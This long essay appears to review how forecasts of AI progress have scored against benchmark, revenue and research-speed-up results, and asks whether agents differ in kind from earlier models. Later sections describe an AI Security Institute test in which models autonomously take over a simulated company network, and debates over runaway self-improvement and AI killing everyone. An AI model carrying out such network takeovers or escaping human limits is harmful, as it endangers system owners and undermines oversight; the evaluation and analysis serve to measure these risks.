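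*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first round of forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video test and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

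The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly bold. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but Samotsvety had no such limit.

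The MATH error was large because Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. It would still have been a poor forecast of mathematical ability, but this would not have been clear from the score for another year.

Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters had given.

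He had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. The improvements he had imagined added up to about 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was 18. Most of those improvements happened, but he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text. Few forecasters record enough for anyone to check their reasoning this way.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. A model passed 55% a year early. The AI experts did better, though Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva before forecasting.

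FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that now have answers, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Despite the superforecasters' strong general forecasting records, both groups underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

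### What 421 people expected of 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

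| Question | Latest value at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
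| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents forecast a gain of 27 points on Cybench, but the actual gain was 47. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Respondents overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 16 points when the actual gain was 9.

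Faulty tests may partly explain the SWE-bench miss. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation because earlier analyses put the share of faulty questions at 5% to 10%. With 82 faulty problems, a model that always wrote a correct solution would score about 84%, and it could reach the forecast 88% only by producing the particular solutions that some of the faulty tests accept. Models might do this from memory, since the audit also found that they had seen some of the problems in training.

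A forecast can also look good because of a flawed benchmark. The FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the published score, but in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. It's therefore less clear how well the forecasters predicted mathematical ability.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because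 OpenAI dropped the category.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

FRI now surveys a standing panel of several hundred people, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and superforecasters. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

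The forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, and the level that experts expected in 2030 arrived years early. The comparison is slightly inexact because the benchmark's problems change over time. GPT-5.2 was tested on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and a later set might be harder. But FRI will use the best score, so the final figure can't fall below 33%.

In August and September 2025, the panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. The median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The sample consisted of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (FRI, *Wave 2*, 2025).

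In November 2026, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of these problems. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If mathematicians accept the proof, the event came about 14 years before the deadline. The 60% forecast would still not be a bad one, because the experts thought the event more likely than not. But if they had spread that 60% evenly over the years, they would have given the event only about a 5% chance of happening by November 2026.

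Aidan McLau had given the same 60% probability to an OpenAI o-series model solving such a problem in 2025. He was wrong, but the claimed proof came less than a year after his deadline. Scoring by deadline counts his forecast as a failure and the experts' as a success, although his date was much closer.

The panel's forecast of artificial general intelligence will take longer to score. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert forecast its arrival in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. In the same round, the panel answered a question about METR's time horizon. That question may be hard to settle because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

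### Test scores and the economy

People often say that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effect on the world. Epoch AI quotes a version of this from Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

Whether the first half of the claim holds depends on who is forecasting. FRI's panel and the 2021 forecasters predicted much too little progress. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected rapid progress, were too low on two benchmarks, close on two and too high on one. Enthusiasts on social media have predicted too much progress. One predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the highest score Taylor found for *2025 in AI predictions* was 37.2%.

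The AI Digest's respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet they forecast only about half of the revenue that the three companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a figure from August 2024 as the starting point, when revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the right starting point, and it grew 4.8-fold.

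High revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not that it makes them more productive. The boldest forecasts about jobs have failed. One commentator wrote in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and Taylor marks this as false. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. But very few people recorded numerical forecasts of productivity or employment for dates that have already passed. FRI's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, up from 2%, and no one can score that forecast yet. It is therefore plausible that forecasters overestimate AI's effect on employment, but they have not overestimated revenue, and their forecasts of other economic effects are mostly untested.

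### Kokotajlo's essay and the forecasters people remember

The best-known successful forecast is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted the development of AI year by year. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of Kokotajlo's later work, presents his essay as a success but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but this also happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

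This is an impressive record for such specific predictions, but people remember the essay because it did well. If 1,000 people each make five guesses with even odds, about 31 will get all five right by luck, and a reader who hears only about those 31 will think them remarkable. Kokotajlo's predictions were much harder than coin tosses, so luck probably doesn't explain all of his success. He may also have written down what a small, well-informed group already believed, in which case the group deserves some of the credit.

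Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI, but she warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it, so her sample may be skewed toward overestimates. Such a sample doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general, and neither does a list of famous successes.

### How AI 2027 has scored so far

The predictions Kokotajlo made after he became known for the essay are a fairer test of him. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, which can happen when there is a long tail of slower possibilities.

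Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that, overall, progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

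The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. If they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They graded themselves, which is a drawback, though here they chose the less flattering number.

The forecasters give two scores for METR's time horizon at 80% success. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error. The higher score may be a fair test of the model, but the lower one is a better test of the public forecast because it uses the line readers saw.

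The forecast of how much AI was helping researchers was even harder to score. The forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original assumption for the start of the scenario. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of them explains that the low grade for this item came mostly from this revision and not from slow growth. When nobody can measure something well, a forecast's score may change only because the estimates were revised.

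### The speed-up that few forecasters expected

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later, then earlier. Between mid-2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that coding had advanced faster than the group expected. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) shortened the timelines only slightly, and the group felt "somewhat more confident".

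Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, in which it guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of that increase, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared the 1.7 figure with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November below 4%.

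All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030, according to Zvi. The authors also calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which had looked too fast at the start of the year.

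The AI 2027 scenario's forecasts seem to have been too fast for what AI can do unaided and too slow for how much it would speed up Anthropic. The scenario implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam estimated the same horizon for OpenAI's agents at roughly nine hours based on capability indexes and 16 minutes based on their actual work. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

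Others also expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, as Zvi reports. Greenblatt's range would give about a fifth to two-fifths of the extra progress that a speed-up of 1.7 times would.

These misses are only as certain as METR's estimate. When METR recalculated the growth in Anthropic's benchmark index under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to the Chinese-language article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). With a total speed-up of 1.1, Greenblatt's forecast would have been too high. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure. The forecasters probably underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, but their forecasts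 might still turn out right for the industry.

If an event happens that a model gave a 4% chance, that doesn't prove the model is bad, since about one in 25 such events should happen. The forecasters treat it as a reason to look for faults in their model, which seems right given how much of their forecast depends on this one quantity. They warn that the new update may also contain modelling errors because they rushed to publish it.

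### Trend lines compared with expert judgement

About a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR published three estimates of how long AI time horizons take to double: 196, 131 and 89 days. Opus 4.5, released 73 days before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending the three trends from there gives about 7, 8 and 9 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

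In 2025, Greenblatt forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days for roughly two years. The same calculation with that doubling time gives a horizon of just over 7 hours, close to the result from the longest trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models had beaten expectations twice in a row and that the horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, the horizon grows about 11-fold in a year, compared with 4.4-fold at the rate Greenblatt forecast.

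Of the three trends METR had published, the steepest came closest to Opus 4.6's measured result and predicted it fairly well. But there was no agreed reason beforehand to prefer that trend, and choosing the best-fitting one afterwards makes progress look more predictable than it was. The comparison also isn't decisive, because METR's measurements of single models are noisy enough to account for much of the difference between the forecasts and the result.

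A forecast is more useful when forecasters commit to a single trend. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI time horizons would grow faster than METR's seven-month doubling, and within days new models matched the faster trend, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*. This was a real forecast, but it was easy in one respect because companies must already have trained the models that confirmed it.

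Extending the trend would have improved forecasts on Cybench, where some respondents ignored it. It would not have helped with MATH in 2021, when there was almost no trend to extend, or with AI company revenue in 2025, when growth sped up. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 suggest that combining a trend with a list of improvements that could change it works best. Neither method did well when the pace changed. A line through Anthropic's earlier scores did not predict the speed-up, and neither did the AI Futures Project's model, even though it included AI's help with research.

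### Sceptics and long timelines

Sceptics have had some clear successes. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had agreed on with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judges this correct, and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the ten. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she judges mostly false.

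Taylor also marks one of her own sceptical predictions as wrong. In 2023, she expected that language models would still fail a puzzle about repeating words in a sentence, or a similar one, in 2025. She underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that the two groups may disagree less about future scores than about what the scores mean. Someone can predict high scores and still expect decades of work before machines replace people. The FRI panel's low forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro is therefore evidence against its judgement of benchmarks, but only weak evidence against its median forecast of 2050 for general intelligence.

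FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the AI 2027 timelines, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. At the end of 2025, its forecast looked stronger because the AI Futures Project had pushed its own dates back by years. After November 2026, it looks weaker. Superhuman coders have not yet arrived, so neither forecast has been proven right, and judging them at either point would have favoured whichever one fit the latest news.

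### Claims that it went as expected

Zvi wrote that METR's finding did not surprise him and that he was puzzled it surprised so many others. He may well have expected it, and he cites an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier that put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. But that document estimated a speed-up that was already under way. Without a number that Zvi recorded before the speed-up, we can't compare his accuracy with that of Greenblatt, whose forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was probably too low. People who publish forecasts can be shown to be wrong, so they look worse than people who only say afterwards that they knew.

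Amodei's remark that progress went about as he expected has the same weakness. He did record a forecast about AI-written code. Taylor scores it as false "in the relevant sense", although it came true at Anthropic when measured by lines of code.

A forecast Anthropic made in 2025 is still unresolved. The company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and the capacity to work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* defines what would count as the forecast coming true and puts the probability at about 6%.

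## Whether today's systems differ in kind from earlier ones

Most forecasts scored so far were about numbers on existing scales, such as a percentage on an exam or a company's revenue. A number can rise exactly as forecast while the system behind it changes in kind, with uses and dangers that the number doesn't measure. The best-known argument for expecting such changes comes from physics.

### Anderson's argument and its use for AI

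In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that simply extrapolating from a few particles would miss them. For example, some materials conduct electricity without resistance when they are very cold, and physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain this 30 years before anyone explained it.

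One of his examples shows how a steady change can end in a difference in kind. In an ammonia molecule, a nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms and flips to the other side about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier, and when he wrote, nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so chemists describe it differently, treating its left- or right-handedness as permanent.

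A difference in kind therefore need not involve a jump or come as a surprise. Anderson notes that scientists worked out the regularity of crystals in the 19th century without any complicated reasoning. He also warns that there may be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and the far more complex systems of biology and culture. His essay gives good reason to look for changes in kind in AI, but it isn't evidence that AI undergoes them.

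Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the 2021 forecasting contest, applied the idea to AI with four examples. Cheap storage made it practical for programs to learn from data. More computing power then let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in a prompt, although nobody had trained them to. The fourth example, grokking, occurs within a single training run. After 1,000 training steps, a small network had learned its training examples perfectly but failed almost every new one. Its score on new examples suddenly began to rise after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

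Steinhardt argued that trends in AI seemed to be breaking more and more often, so anyone who extrapolates trends should expect extrapolation to fail. But he admits in *Appendix More Is Different In Other Domains* that relying on four data points is "pretty sketchy", and that he may have picked them to suit the story. He therefore looked at other sciences, found such changes very common, especially in biology, and concluded that we should expect them in AI by default. That seems a reasonable starting assumption, but we can't use it to predict which abilities will change or when.

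### Three criteria

Almost any large improvement can pass for a change in kind if nobody defines the term. Three criteria make the claim testable:

- The system does a sort of task that its predecessors could not do at all.
- Its developers made it with a different sort of training.
- Society has to treat it differently, for instance because people can no longer check its work before it takes effect.

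A system can meet some of these criteria and not others. Steinhardt gives the example of uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but sustains a nuclear reaction when enough is packed together. Governments have to treat the larger amount differently, even though it is the same material. Similarly, a larger AI model trained in the old way could do things smaller ones can't and require different treatment.

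The words "at all" make the first criterion hard to meet. An earlier model may have scored zero only because the test was small, the scoring was strict or its answers were in the wrong format.

### From predicting text to working for hours

GPT-3 continued a passage of text, whereas an agent in 2026 receives a goal, runs programs, reads the results and keeps working for hours. METR's 50% time horizon rose at least 240-fold, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On that scale the two models differ only in degree. But the S-curve METR fits always predicts a success rate above zero, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was unable to do a day's work.

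Developers added reinforcement learning on tasks to the prediction of text. This change was gradual, since they were already using human ratings as rewards before the reasoning models of 2024. A new training method can also produce the same kind of system, so the change does not establish that today's systems differ in kind from earlier ones.

The third criterion provides the strongest argument that today's systems differ in kind. A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until it is acted on by a person, who has a chance to notice a mistake. An agent may take many actions before anyone reads what it has done, so its owner has to limit in advance what it may do or watch it while it works. The Hugging Face attack showed what can happen when such limits fail. This problem comes from giving a model tools and time, and a higher exam score would not have created it.

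### Research mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

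This is a large improvement in 14 months, but it doesn't meet the first criterion. The best model of July 2025 could already solve two or three of these problems. The problems also have known answers, whereas a research mathematician often has to prove something without knowing whether it is true.

Several claims from 2026 concern problems of that sort. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the same one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with computer-checkable proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed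 in November.

Mathematicians have much less to check once Lean accepts a proof, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem and that the proof doesn't rely on unjustified assumptions. The largest results remain claims until mathematicians have made these checks. It is also unclear how much of the Riemann proof depended on the mathematician using Claude.

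If even one of these major proofs holds up, AI will have done something that no system could do a few years ago. The underlying skill may still have grown gradually, because a small gain in ability can take a system from proofs slightly easier than the hardest ones mathematicians have managed to slightly harder ones, which count as discoveries.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the test harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive environments, similar to video games, that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test's release.

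On the same day in September, however, Astra also scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it used two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model's moves to the test and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The lower score came from a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

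One model's scores on the two harnesses differed by 37 points, more than the 33-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra in a like-for-like comparison. A low score on a new test can therefore reflect the harness as much as the model, and the 0.5% from March may understate what the models of that time could have done. Finding out by how much would require running those models again with better software.

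The 99.9% score is for the system a company gets when it uses Astra with OpenAI's features. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% shows how much the models themselves improved, and it is still very large. Even a perfect score would only show that a system can learn unfamiliar games, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### A network takeover in 32 steps

The difference between doing part of a task and doing all of it is easy to see in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had long used hacking puzzles that each test a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. But a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence across many machines, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI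 estimates would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, took over the network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

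A simple calculation shows how steady progress on the steps can produce a sudden change in the result. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step, and an attempt ends at the first failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the first and third rows, the chance of completing a step rises by less than a tenth, while the share of takeover attempts that succeed rises about fifteenfold. All-or-nothing scoring of exam answers creates jumps in the same way, but here a full takeover matters to the network's owner however anyone counts the steps.

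The results suggest that the steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 16 steps should have finished about one attempt in five, but no model before Mythos Preview finished any. The averages also imply that Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts reached about step 18, hardly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Most of the gain in the average came from the three attempts that finished. Perhaps a few hard steps near the middle stopped both models, and Mythos Preview could sometimes get past them, but this is a guess based on only ten attempts.

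AISI says the exercise differs in important ways from real networks. It concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access. That meets the first criterion because earlier models never finished the exercise, though it is well short of breaking into a bank. Developers already treat such systems differently. In September, for example, OpenAI restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

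The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview also makes forecasting harder. Forecasters usually plot abilities against the release dates of new models, but an improvement between versions of the same model has no release date to plot. AISI points out that such an improvement can change its estimate of what the best AI can do.

### Where answers can be checked

All of these jumps came on tasks with a clear result. FrontierMath answers can be marked right or wrong, Lean can check proofs, and games and network attacks end in success or failure. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because a program can give the reward. A sceptic can therefore argue that AI has become extremely good at checkable problems and has changed much less on other tasks, such as judging which research question is worth a year's work.

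Benchmarks can't show whether progress has been faster on tasks that are easy to check than on other work. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can score easily and reliably, so they would see jumps mainly on those tasks even if progress were equally fast elsewhere. Evidence about other work has to come from other sources.

Revenue is one possible source of evidence. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do what their office staff do, since the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. It estimates that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. The gap was probably closer to three, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, a thousandth of $30 trillion.

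Capable AI systems could also bring in little revenue. If competing companies sold AI labour for a hundredth of a human wage, they could replace a great deal of work and still earn little. But large firms would then be cutting staff on a huge scale, and the boldest forecasts of that have failed so far. It therefore still seems right to infer from low revenue that AI could not do most of an office worker's job in late 2025. Low revenue is weaker evidence against a change in kind, because a system that can take over a company network needs different treatment even if it does accounting badly.

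### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual and abrupt change

People argued about whether AI would advance abruptly long before useful language models existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades or centuries, as farming and industry had, while Yudkowsky thought it might leap far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours.

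In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose view lies between the two. They disagreed mainly about what the world will look like just before AI becomes extremely powerful (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano reasoned that somebody will first build a slightly worse version, which will already have enormous effects. He had therefore predicted that the world's economic output will double within some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone almost instantly.

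Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, but they have not come close to reaching the Moon. He also compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, which is only 0.2% higher, the reaction grows by about the same factor.

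Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. If a general ability is valuable, they will accept an early version that is weak and slow or expensive. He also expects intense competition and investment to use up the easy gains that make sudden leaps possible. Whether he is right depends largely on whether a small improvement can tip self-improving AI into runaway growth, as a small change can tip a reactor near its critical point into a runaway reaction. No one had such an AI system to examine in 2021.

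Progress that is "continuous" in Christiano's sense can still be fast. He expected that AI would at some point make the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 12 months. In practice, his view differs from Yudkowsky's in that people would see the first doubling and have some time to react.

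### How the record bears on the dispute

Investment in AI has fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected AI companies to attract vast sums, eventually trillions, well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports the four companies' planned capital spending for one year, much of it for AI. Christiano also expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they sped up programming considerably, which describes the years since 2021 quite well.

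In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, however, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Google and OpenAI announced gold-level results in July 2025. Commenters disagreed about whether these met the bet's exact terms, but Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly better.

Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so the result should double the weight that a neutral observer gives Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. If no AI had managed it, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10%, because 92% is about 1.1 times 84%. Christiano agreed with this arithmetic in principle but added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

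The medal is also weak evidence of an abrupt change. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Christiano had warned that an unusually easy set of problems in any of the four years could decide the bet. He had put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and the 2025 result fits that forecast.

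The 2026 tests give some support to both sides. The average number of steps on AISI's exercise rose from 16 to 22, which looks continuous, but the number of complete takeovers went from none to some, which looks more like a jump. Yudkowsky had said that people would always be able to find, in hindsight, some quantity that changed smoothly. He is right, so "continuous progress" is a poor description unless someone names the quantity beforehand. But his own view is also hard to test. He told Christiano that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI becomes far more capable, so gradual progress so far is only weak evidence against his view.

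Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought the important period would begin when AI could do much of the work of improving AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the first substantial evidence about that period. METR guessed that AI alone had raised the company's pace by a factor of about 1.7 by October 2026, which is close to Christiano's first doubling. But Christiano was talking about the whole field, and OpenAI found only a small increase at its own company. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI research at all, and METR's wide range of 1.3 to 3 suggests his doubt was partly justified.

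So far the approach to automated research looks more like what Christiano described, with large investments and visible partial successes. His prediction about the economy looks less likely to hold. The world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right and such a system quickly transforms the economy, there won't be time for a four-year doubling first. Most people's lives would then change abruptly even though AI's test scores had improved gradually.

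### Whether anyone expected the change

Whether a development surprised people does not show whether it was a change in kind. The jump in MATH scores in 2022 surprised forecasters, but the models were doing more of what they already did. Some people did foresee a change in kind, the development of AI into agents. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "frighteningly accurate".

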